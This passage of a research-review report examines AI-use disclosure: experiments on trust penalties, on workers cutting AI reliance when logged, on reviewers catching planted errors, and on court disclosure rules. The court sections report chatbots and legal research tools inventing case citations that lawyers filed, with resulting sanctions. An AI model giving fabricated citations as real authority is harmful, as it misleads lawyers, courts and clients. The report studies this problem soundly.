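Not every experiment finds a penalty, and the clearest exception is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (November 2026). It tested disclosure of AI help in a commit message, the short note that accompanies a change to a program, and found no penalty. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai's team had reported. The code author's seniority did sway reviewers.

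They offer two explanations. The first is that their reviewers worked where AI use was routine and felt comfortable telling managers and colleagues about it. Similarly, in the earlier engineering data, reviewers who had adopted AI themselves imposed no penalty, and the overall result came from a population in which only 41 per cent had adopted it. The second is that the commit message named the human as author and AI as a tool, so nobody could doubt who was accountable for the code.

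The two explanations lead to different advice, because an overseer can change the wording of a disclosure much more quickly than a workplace culture. The evidence for the cultural explanation is mixed. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose own teams celebrated AI, and these participants rated AI users as more efficient than people who did not mention AI. But Atlassian did not assign people to teams at random, and those on enthusiastic teams may have been enthusiastic before they joined. Schilke and Reimann found that favourable attitudes to technology reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it, and Reimann told Ober that the loss persisted among people who used AI frequently.

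The kind of work probably explains part of the disagreement. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports experiments in which people criticised using AI to write code or organise schedules far less than using it for social tasks, where they took it as a sign that the user cared less. A legal brief or a journal article falls somewhere between these two kinds of task, so there is no good reason to assume that a judge would react as the code reviewers did.

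More specific disclosures may also help. Wang, who estimated that mandatory disclosure reduced the funds AI projects raised on Kickstarter, also ran experiments in which potential backers read project descriptions. They were far less willing to pledge to projects that relied heavily on AI. But when the creator explained the AI use more explicitly, backers suspected less "AI washing" (misleading claims about AI), thought the creator more competent and were more willing to pledge. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, concludes that not all AI disclosures involve a trade-off between transparency and trust. About two-thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures. Schilke and Reimann's softer wordings did not help, which is evidence against this, though reassuring readers that a human checked the text is different from explaining what the AI did.

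The overseer may also be an AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers received papers that were identical except for the statement on AI use. It found no evidence of a penalty when the statement described AI as an assistant, but the reviewers marked papers down when the statement reported agentic use, in which the AI carries out parts of the research itself. Researchers who expect this penalty have a reason to understate the AI's role in the work that most needs checking.

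The paper suggests that journals could require the statement without showing it to the reviewer who rates the submission. An editor could still use it to decide which submissions need a closer check. Different people would then rate the work and police it, a separation that a judge reading a brief can't easily make.

It is too early to say whether the penalty is shrinking, and Schilke and Reimann call this unclear in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. The null result among code reviewers is recent, but so is the large penalty Atlassian found, even though 94 per cent of the workers in its accompanying survey said they used AI at work. Widespread use has evidently not removed the stigma. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors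 and rated those who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so overseers cannot simply wait for a younger generation. These studies differ in task, wording and audience, whereas a proper test would put the same vignette to similar people every year.

### What workers do when a log reveals their AI use

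A penalty for disclosing AI use gives people a reason to hide it, but does not show that they do. The most direct experiment would let people use AI on a real task, require a random half of them to disclose it, and compare their statements with usage logs. The experiments described here on users' own behaviour instead told people in advance whether others would know about the AI, and observed how they worked.

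The strongest of these experiments is in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog ran it in July 2025 and reported the same main figures that November, before the 2026 paper. He hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as dog, clock or truck. After each choice, the worker saw an AI system's recommendation and, if it differed, could keep the original answer or switch. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

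The reward for doing well was a second job at double the pay, which he offered to about 30 per cent of the workers. A human resources specialist, also hired on Upwork, scored each anonymised worker from 0 to 100, and higher scores raised the chance of a second job. Almog randomly assigned workers to one of three conditions and told them what the specialist would see:

- only their final accuracy (the private condition);
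- their accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer;
- the same two figures, with a note that Almog had assured the specialist of the candidates' careful screening and strong record on the platform.

In all three, he told workers that he had instructed the specialist to judge only who would be most accurate in another session of the same AI-assisted task. Heavy AI use should therefore not have counted against anyone.

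Workers nevertheless switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 per cent of cases when the specialist could see it, against 30.5 per cent in private. Counting only the images on which worker and AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64 to 56 per cent. Final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. (The figures for visible use pool the second and third conditions.)

Neither greater effort nor better judgement explains why the visible group took less AI advice. These workers spent about two seconds longer on each of their own first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also weren't choosier about which advice to take, and in effect rejected good advice at random. When Almog randomly reversed 14 per cent of the switches in the private group's data, enough to match the visible group's rate, the private group's gain from AI advice fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly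 the visible group's 20.3.

Almog had predicted that the reassurance would undo part of the effect, but workers who received it behaved like those who didn't. Many said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. An overseer who tells people that AI use won't count against them therefore can't assume they will act as if that were true.

Almog also examined what the workers were afraid of. After the task, they could choose one sentence praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement to appear in the public feedback on their profile. In the private condition, 11.9 per cent chose confidence, compared with 25.8 per cent of workers who expected the feedback to reveal whether they used more AI than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, but the difference suggests that workers thought heavy AI use would make them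 look unsure of themselves.

### How evaluators treat AI use when accuracy is all that counts

Almog tested whether the fear was justified using workers who returned for the second job. He asked 93 of those whose AI use had been visible to score 20 profiles of other returning workers, each showing accuracy and the rate of switching, which measured AI reliance. A high score made an evaluator more likely to be matched with that worker, and the evaluator's bonus depended partly on the matched worker's accuracy in the second job. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36, so three extra switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. In separate analyses of each evaluator, AI reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores of 70 evaluators, and the effect was negative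 for 69 of them.

These judgements came from workers who had just been judged themselves, not from the specialist. The workers might have reasoned that people who switch often are less accurate without AI, which is often true. But the second job also came with AI advice, and the evaluators could already see how accurate each worker was with that advice.

Almog's model shows what such a penalty does to a worker who wants a high score. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer, p, is below the AI's reliability, κ. If each additional switch also costs her λ, measured in units of accuracy, she should switch only when

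p ≤ κ − λ

If κ is 0.85 and λ is the evaluators' 0.36, the cut-off drops to 0.49. She therefore keeps an answer that she believes has an even chance of being right and passes up one with an 85 per cent chance. She is responding sensibly to a scoring system that marks her down for how she reached a correct answer.

The software in this experiment recorded every switch, so workers did not declare their AI use themselves and could not hide it. The result therefore applies at least as much to employers who monitor AI through usage logs as to those who ask staff to declare it. The workers responded by using less AI. With a declaration form, they could also have kept switching and said nothing, and some of those who cut back under the log might well have done so. The experiment does not show how many would have.

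Whether using AI less is bad depends on the AI. Here it lowered accuracy because the workers got only 55 per cent of images right unaided, while the AI got 85 per cent. If a log or a disclosure rule led a lawyer to stop asking a chatbot for precedents, there might be fewer fabricated citations, which would satisfy the overseer. The task was also unlike most office work, since it was short, done for an unfamiliar employer, and used an image classifier rather than a language model. But these were real workers competing for real pay, and Almog designed the instructions so that AI use would matter as little as possible to their reputations. In a companion experiment, he found that people reduced their use of AI advice even when their reputation did not affect their pay.

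### When the label is the same for a little AI and a lot

In another experiment, *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* (*Information Systems Research*), Jussupow and colleagues found the opposite reaction among artists and designers. The participants made images with AI and knew beforehand whether viewers would learn about it. When they expected disclosure, most withdrew from the creative process and left more of it to the AI.

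In the first experiment, researchers asked design students to make two AI images on the theme "What Is Beauty?", assuming that viewers would not know about the AI in the first image but would know about it in the second. Twelve students tried to keep the undisclosed image realistic, and one did so for the disclosed image. Ten worked to remove AI errors from the undisclosed image, and none did so for the disclosed one. One student said that if the viewer does not know, the picture "must be free of errors or artifacts". Secrecy gave students a reason both to check for errors and to hide their use of AI, which involve much the same work in AI images. Because every student made the undisclosed image first, practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference.

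The second experiment avoided that problem by putting about 120 designers into four separate groups. They made "A Portrait of a Good Life" with an image generator for a panel that was either experienced with such tools or not, and that either would or would not learn about the AI use. *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (Rhein-Main-Universitäten, 2026) found that designers who expected an inexperienced panel to learn about the AI use wrote prompts with 31.9 per cent fewer words and reported 13.9 per cent less effort. With an experienced panel, the effects were small and not statistically significant.

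The researchers think that designers held back because they feared the audience would not recognise their contribution. Consistent with this, lay viewers rated images lower when they learned about the AI, largely because they assumed that the designer had made less effort, while experienced raters did not. Another result fits the explanation less well. The researchers had predicted in advance that designers would expect disclosure to make their images seem less creative, but the data did not support that prediction.

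One plausible reason that Almog's workers used less AI while these designers relied on it more is the difference in what their audiences would see. The specialist saw a number that rose with every switch, so workers looked better each time they avoided one. The designers had to use the generator, and their yes-or-no label would read the same after ten careful prompts or one lazy one. If that is the explanation, a single line saying "AI was used" gives people little credit for restraint, and a rule that requires people to report what the AI did, as the AJPS rule does, has an advantage over it even if editors never act on the reports.

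### Writers who expect an AI detector

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces on remote work with access to a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. The warning did not reduce AI use overall, though some of the warned writers gave up the chatbot altogether. The warned group exchanged more messages with the chatbot and spent longer on each piece, and their final texts overlapped with its output almost as much as the others' did (a median score of 0.953 against 0.978, where 1 is a straight copy).

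Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of essays, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's essay 54 per cent of the time. Excluding one participant who had never used the chatbot lowers this to 52 per cent. Tabach's significance test also overstates the certainty, because it treats 1,999 judgements of the same 41 essays as independent. He recruited the writers largely from his own network, and a bad detection score would have had no consequences for them. A student facing a misconduct hearing has far more reason to disguise the text, or to write it herself.

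## Experiments on whether disclosure helps readers catch errors

Disclosing AI use makes people less trusted, so a disclosure rule has to help overseers catch errors to make up for that loss. The direct test is to plant known errors in documents, tell only some readers that AI helped write them, and count the errors each group finds. Few experimenters have done all of this. Many more have measured something related, such as how long readers look at a text, how much they change it, or how highly they rate it.

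### Closer reading and general discounting

A disclosure label can make readers find more fault because they read more closely, or because they think less of all labelled work, good or bad. Researchers can distinguish these effects by measuring false alarms (objections to sound work), but not by counting the errors readers catch, since that number rises in both cases.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, puts this into a formula. If H is the share of faulty items that a reader flags and F is the share of sound items that she flags, her ability to tell them apart is

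d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose that 20 of the 400 AI-assisted filings in the invented court misdescribe a real case. A judge who doesn't know about the AI use suspects half of those 20 and a tenth of the 380 sound filings, so her d′ is 1.28. Once the filings are labelled, she suspects 70 per cent of the faulty ones, or 14 instead of 10. If she has read more closely and still suspects only a tenth of the sound filings, her d′ has risen to 1.81. If she is merely discounting labelled filings, and so is readier to object, her d′ is still 1.28 and she now suspects 22 per cent of the sound filings, or 85 instead of 38.

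Discounting does little harm when suspicion only leads to a quick check that clears the author. It does more harm when the objection itself penalizes the author, as with a low grade or a rejected paper.

Studies that collect only ratings cannot show whether disclosure helps readers find more errors. In one such study, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), 786 people rated short essays and stories. Raters who knew that ChatGPT had helped gave lower marks, especially when it had written the first draft, and they disagreed more about the same text. In another, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 Japanese readers judged an author before and after learning that AI had produced part of the text. Their trust in the author and their view of the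 author's competence generally fell, although the text had not changed.

An experiment on news headlines by Altay and Gilardi (2024) comes closer, because some headlines were true and others false. According to Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, labeling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate whether or not it was true, as one would expect from discounting.

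### What writers change when they know the source

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured how people change a text instead of what they think of it. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a second abstract for each of 45 published computer science papers. They paid 297 people with a background in computer science to prepare three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. Some worked on the original abstracts and others on the AI versions, and half of each group knew which kind they had.

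Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published original, without knowing where the draft had come from. Writers earned a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted their work. The software recorded every keystroke, and the researchers counted how many characters differed between the draft and the final text.

| Draft | Characters changed, source unknown | Characters changed, source known | Accepted, source unknown | Accepted, source known |
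|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 310 | 248 | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 245 | 211 | 70.6% | 77.3% |

Writers who did not know whether a draft came from a person or an AI changed human drafts by 65 characters more than AI drafts. Among writers who knew, the gap was 37 characters and no longer statistically significant. The gap shrank mostly because writers who knew the source edited human drafts less, by a statistically significant 62 characters. They also changed 35 fewer characters in AI drafts, but that drop could be chance. Hazra and colleagues think disclosure worked mainly as a social signal that made writers hold back from rewriting another person's work.

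Among writers who said they would use AI themselves, edits to the AI drafts fell markedly when the drafts were labeled. If the label had made these writers check the text more carefully for mistakes, edits should have increased.

However, the number of edits is a poor guide to the number of errors found. Cutting "methodology" to "method" changes five characters, while correcting a result from 72 to 27 per cent changes two. The researchers planted no errors, so a writer who made no edits may not have missed any. The writers' bonus depended on acceptance by reviewers, who judged how well the abstract presented the research. Only the writers learned the source. The reviewers acted as the overseers but were never told, so the experiment is more like a colleague taking over a draft than a judge reading a brief.

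AI drafts were accepted more often when the writer knew their source, which suggests that disclosure may still help, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the amount of editing, since heavily edited abstracts were accepted more often. But writers who knew about the AI edited less on average, which should have lowered their acceptance rate. If the improvement is real, it probably came from better-chosen edits.

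### How readers look at labelled news

Prajod's team tracked the eyes of people reading short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no AI-use notice. They then read eight more, with a one-line notice for one group and a detailed notice for the other. The detailed notices listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

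Readers looked at articles with one-line notices for 10 per cent longer in total than at articles without a notice, and at articles with detailed notices for 7 per cent less time. The difference between the two kinds of notice was statistically significant. The difference between a one-line notice and none was significant only for lifestyle articles, where it reached 22 per cent. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a one-line notice tells readers that AI was involved but leaves them searching the text for what it did, whereas a detailed notice explains this.

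A less comfortable possible explanation for the same result is that readers relaxed because the detailed notice assured them that a person had already checked the article. A lawyer's certificate gives a judge the same assurance.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the same team also measured whether readers looked into an article's origins. Readers could spend a token to check the source behind each article, though this revealed only the source's headline and the news organisation's logo. They spent 0.31 tokens per article without a notice, 0.42 with a one-line notice and 0.46 with a detailed one. Readers therefore checked sources most with the detailed notice, even though they spent less time reading. In interviews, 22 readers gave interest in the topic as a reason for spending tokens and 19 mentioned trust.

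The two papers appear to describe the same 34 readers, so they count as one small study. The articles without a notice always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the differences between articles with and without one. The team recruited 40 people but dropped six (15 per cent) who said they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session, even though the instructions told them to read it. Since people missed notices even in a laboratory, busy editors will probably miss some too.

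### Planted errors in computer code

Code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before they enter a program, suits these experiments because researchers can plant a bug and know where it is. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in code that people had written before AI coding tools were common. They gave the code to 32 working software practitioners and labeled some passages as the output of an invented chatbot. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others.

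Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, and the extra time grew with the difficulty of the code. The increase was negligible for very short passages, about 5 seconds on top of 15 for a tangled six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, for the most demanding one. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same size whether or not it was labelled, and the researchers take this to mean that they read labelled code no more thoroughly. Many reviewers believed they had.

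The label also changed what some reviewers looked for. Those who distrusted AI checked the logic, while those who trusted it expected sound logic and looked for untidy style. One test manager said he paid labelled code little attention unless he had time to spare. The label included the prompt supposedly given to the chatbot, and 14 of the 32 used the prompt, some of them to check whether the code did what it had asked for, which a label saying only that AI was used would not have let them do.

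Khojah and colleagues did not score how many bugs the reviewers found, and told the reviewers so beforehand. The Microsoft experiment that found no disclosure penalty did not analyse bug detection either. In that experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight bugs. They analysed ratings, a hiring recommendation and the number of comments. The AI label did not change how many comments the engineers left, but a comment can be about a bug or about a variable's name. The researchers could still match the comments to the known bugs and calculate a detection rate.

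Two experiments did measure whether people dealt correctly with known errors, and they disagree.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small programs containing 12 bugs that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had introduced. The half who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7 per cent of the bugs, while the others fixed 44.6 per cent. Those who knew also reported more effort and looked at the material for 23 per cent longer.

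This is the best evidence that disclosure can help an overseer, but it comes from only 14 people in each group. Everyone knew the task was to find and repair faults, so even the uninformed group had a reason for suspicion that a judge reading an ordinary brief lacks. The informed participants also seem to have used Copilot more while making repairs, which may explain part of their advantage. The success rate counts only repaired bugs, so it doesn't capture needless rewrites of sound code.

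In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to accept or reject a proposed code change labelled as the work of a person or an AI. Some changes were correct and others were not, so the researchers could count both the wrong changes that reviewers accepted and the correct ones they rejected. The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but complicated code led reviewers to accept more wrong changes.

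This result is evidence against both closer reading and discounting, but it cannot exclude a moderate effect of either. If each person judged one change and half of the changes were wrong, about 96 people per label judged a wrong one. An experiment of that size would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points but often miss one of 10. The tasks also differed, since Tang's participants had 20 minutes per program to act on what they knew, while Singh's could decide with one click. A label may help only readers who have the time and means to follow it up.

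Older evidence leans towards readers discounting work labelled as machine-made. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe a 2020 experiment by Huang and others in which students accepted code changes somewhat less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. The machine named was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models.

### What reviewers say they do

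Rahman's team also surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about code written mainly by AI. Sixty-one per cent said they demanded more evidence before approving it than they would for a person's code. If doubt remained, 44 per cent would block an AI's change and 19 per cent a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution even after the code had passed automated tests. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's version than a person's without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always followed the one about people, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

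Khojah's reviewers also described themselves as more careful than their eye movements suggested, so these answers need support from behavioural evidence. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) provides some. It analysed real review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds over AI-generated code than over human code. They may have been more vigilant because they knew the source, or the AI-generated code may have needed more fixing.

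### An experiment that would settle it

Suppose researchers give about 250 practising lawyers two hours each to review the same eight short briefs, four of them written with AI help. Two of the AI-assisted briefs contain four planted errors between them, as do two of the others, and the remaining four briefs are clean. The errors should need a human reader to find them, such as a real case cited for something it did not decide, or a quotation missing the word "not". Fabricated citations would be a poor choice because software can look them up, whether or not AI helped write the brief.

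The researchers assign the lawyers at random to three groups:

- one learns nothing about AI use;
- one sees a single line on each AI-assisted brief, stating that AI was used;
- one sees a notice on the same briefs that explains what the AI did and in which paragraphs.

The main outcome is the share of the eight errors for which a lawyer marks the passage and explains what is wrong. The researchers also count objections to sound passages and record the minutes spent on each brief. If lawyers who see no notice find half the errors, a study with about 80 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent, allowing for differences in skill between lawyers.

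The two-hour limit matters because overseers also have limited time. Lawyers who spend more time on marked briefs have less for unmarked ones, so they might find two more errors in the marked briefs and two fewer in the unmarked. Because both kinds of brief contain the same number of errors, shifting attention between them gains nothing, and any rise in the total number of errors found has to come from better reading.

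One session would not be enough, because the notice is new to people in a laboratory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a label on nearly every change may tire reviewers and go unnoticed. The researchers should bring the same lawyers back after they have seen the notice on most of what they read for several months.

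## Court filings and sanctions cases

Judges began writing AI rules before anyone had tested them in experiments, and one case prompted the first rules. In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. The Express Tribune reports that Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, partly for "false and misleading statements to the court". No US judge had issued an AI disclosure rule when the lawyers filed the brief, so such a rule cannot explain why they misled the court.

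### How the rules spread

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (*Judicature*, 2023) traces the reaction to the Avianca brief, which the New York Times reported on May 27, 2023. Three days later, Judge Starr in Texas issued the first order, which introduced the certificate that AI users and non-users can both sign. By June 8, three more federal judges had written rules, all different. Judge Michael Baylson's rule in Pennsylvania covered any kind of AI used "in any way". Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required filers to name the tool and explain how they had used it. Judge Stephen Vaden, then on the US Court of International Trade, also required a certificate that the AI had not leaked confidential business information. Courts in Manitoba and Yukon followed before the end of June.

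Some courts soon backed away from requiring disclosure. Fuentes withdrew his order after almost a year, and according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, he told a conference that it was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome. The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed certificate at about the same time. The Illinois Supreme Court issued nonbinding advice that judges should not require disclosure, but National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) notes that several Illinois judges still do.

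Rules have expanded elsewhere, and the federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii now require anyone filing before any of their judges to disclose AI use and certify that they checked the filing. But most courts that address AI only urge care. In late 2025, the law firm Ropes & Gray counted 522 US court orders that suggested caution, 224 that required disclosure or verification, and six that prohibited AI.

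The newest state rules mostly favour verification. New York's policy against required disclosure took effect in June 2026. In Florida, where Miami-Dade and other trial courts had started to require disclosure, the state Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026. Filers must now verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas.

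In the same week, a federal judge in Orlando began requiring disclosure. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires every filing in her cases to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the filer used AI. The judge may strike a filing if the statement doesn't match the order's wording exactly. Other judges require disclosure only after something goes wrong. In FindLaw's *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), a Texas federal court ordered it after a man representing himself admitted that AI had caused the errors in his part of a report.

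### Four declarations in 28,000 filings

Canada's Federal Court provides the clearest figures on compliance. It mainly hears challenges to immigration decisions. Since December 20, 2023, it has required a declaration in any document that contains AI-generated content, and in May 2024 it promised that a declaration would not, in itself, count against anyone.

By November 2024, the Federal Court had received two declarations of AI use, one in English and one in French. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, quotes Justice Alan Diner's comment that among the 24,000 cases the court expected that year, "we know that more than two have used artificial intelligence". Diner and a colleague explained the rule in videos the court posted. In CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton put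 the total for 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings. The court's latest count appears to be "only 4–5 at last check" in May 2025, recorded in the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). In October 2025, Crampton still called the number very small.

Not every filing needed a declaration, so these figures don't give a disclosure rate. If only 1 per cent of the 28,000 filings contained AI-generated text, four declarations among those 280 filings would be a rate of 1.4 per cent. If 10 per cent did, the rate would be 0.14 per cent.

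Crampton suggested that filers might not be using AI, might not know about the rule, or might be ignoring it on purpose. The first explanation can't account for much of the gap, because more than half the lawyers at one immigration meeting indicated by a show of hands that they used AI. Some of them use it for tasks the rule doesn't cover, such as checking grammar, but even a small fraction of the group would have filed more than four declarations.

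There is evidence for both of the other explanations. In *Hussein*, a Federal Court (2025) ruling, an immigration lawyer had relied on cases invented by Visto.ai, a legal AI tool. His letter of apology never mentioned the notice that required him to declare the tool, which suggests that he did not know about it or hoped not to discuss it. Ignorance does not explain the missing declaration in *Lloyd's Register v. Choi*, another Federal Court (2025) ruling. Munchang Choi, who represented himself, had given a labour tribunal more than 30 false legal references, and the tribunal had then told him about the court's rule. He later filed a motion in the Federal Court that cited a non-existent case, and he admitted using AI for drafting and research, but he still made no declaration. The judge removed his motion from the file and ordered him to pay $500 in costs.

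Another possibility is that people know the rule but don't think it applies to them. Diner's video tells filers to ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it even if she then looks up every one. But the written notice exempts AI suggestions that a person considers and types in, so a lawyer who reads it could reasonably conclude she has nothing to declare. At the May 2025 meeting, 17 months after the rule began, a lawyer representing the intellectual property bar still asked when a declaration was required.

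The Canadian figures are strong evidence that people ignore the rule. They can't show that it drove AI use underground, because lawyers had no reason to volunteer the information before 2023, and the number of disclosures can't fall much below four. The notice did make it a breach for lawyers to stay silent about AI use, which had been normal until then.

### A $100 penalty and a silent opponent

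The lawyer in *Hussein* did not admit to using AI until the court had written to him four times. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court*, a law firm's summary of the first ruling, reports that the judge found the AI use "not only undeclared but concealed". In June 2025, Associate Judge Catharine Moore ordered him to pay $100 personally, the court's first such order for undeclared AI use. She wrote that the issue was his failure to declare the AI use, not the use itself.

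She kept the sum small partly because he had apologised and had not charged his client. She also criticised the government's lawyers, who had not told the court about the fake cases and did not respond to any of its four letters. Crampton explains in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) that the main purpose of the declaration is to prompt the other side to look more closely at the citations. In this case, the government's lawyers either missed the fake citations or said nothing about them.

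Crampton called the $100 "a signal" and threatened higher costs and contempt proceedings. The size of the sanction matters less than the chance of being caught. Using the example numbers from the earlier model of a platform's creators, a user who faces no penalty beyond the audience's reaction does better by disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above about two-thirds. Here the court learned of the undeclared AI use because two of the cited cases did not exist, so lawyers who don't declare AI use but check their citations run little risk of being caught.

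### Canada's other rules and Ontario's certificate

Most Canadian courts and tribunals do not ask about AI. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, searched for their policies in July 2026:

| Policy | Courts and tribunals | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI policy | 167 | 67.1% |
| Some AI rule or guidance | 82 | 32.9% |
| Of these, require disclosure | 19 | 7.6% |
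| Of these, prohibit some uses | 6 | 2.4% |

The 19 disclosure rules require different amounts of detail. Saskatchewan's labour board accepts one sentence saying that the party used AI, while the Alberta Utilities Commission asks parties to say which paragraphs they used it for and how. British Columbia's Provincial Court expects parties to disclose AI use only when the judge asks. Yukon's Supreme Court adopted a disclosure rule in 2023 and added a certificate of verification in 2026. The six prohibitions cover matters such as AI-generated witness statements and evidence, and none covers legal research.

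Ontario makes lawyers certify that the authorities in every factum are authentic, however they found them. Anyone can see when the certificate is missing, whereas under the Federal Court's rule a missing declaration may only mean that the lawyer used no AI.

A missing certificate doesn't by itself stop a bad filing. In *Ko v. Li*, the Ontario factum that contained fake cases also lacked the certificate, and the judge notified the lawyer of the omission afterwards, according to the law firm Cassels. If a clerk had rejected every factum without a certificate, she would at least have had to sign one before filing. Nobody has measured whether Ontario lawyers file fewer fabricated citations than they did before the rule. Macintosh Zheng counts 186 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations by early July 2026, up from 111 in March, but does not break them down by type of rule.

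### What the databases count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the most widely used count of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented. He leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and does not try to track every use of AI or every fake citation.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions on his list in late December 2025. By October 10, 2026, the list had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Demir gives a slightly later total of 2,203, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, over 200 more than the list held at the end of 2025, so part of the growth comes from Charlotin finding older decisions.

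In early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached a warning about invented citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library. All three include only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about.

About 60 per cent of the US cases on Charlotin's list in June involved people representing themselves, and 40 per cent involved lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half the firms were lawyers working alone, and another 40 per cent had 2 to 25 lawyers. She describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, which partly explains their share of the cases. These lawyers may also have less help with checking and less money for databases. Only 34 of the cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools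 in six and Lexis's in three.

Several disclosure rules leave a gap for legal research tools. Judge Boyko's ban exempts legal databases, and the Orlando order exempts "traditional" research on them. But Demir cites a test in which commercial legal research tools gave invented or false answers to 17 to 33 per cent of questions, so a lawyer can follow Boyko's order and still file a fabricated citation from an exempt product.

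### Why rising counts settle nothing

The rising total also depends on how many people file, how many of them use AI and how many fakes judges notice, so it doesn't prove that disclosure requirements "are not working", contrary to the National Law Review's June article. In Canada's Federal Court, about 32,000 immigration cases were expected in 2025, up from an average of 6,000 a year before the pandemic.

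The models have changed too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of the default model in free ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent in the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less familiar cases, which take longer to check. Fabrications could therefore have risen after a court adopted a rule, even if the rule made its lawyers more careful.

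Many of the listed decisions also come from courts that had no disclosure rule. In Canada, more than 90 per cent of courts and tribunals have none, so a national total is little evidence of what happens in the 19 that do. For the same reason, supporters of the rules cannot claim that the total would have been higher without them.

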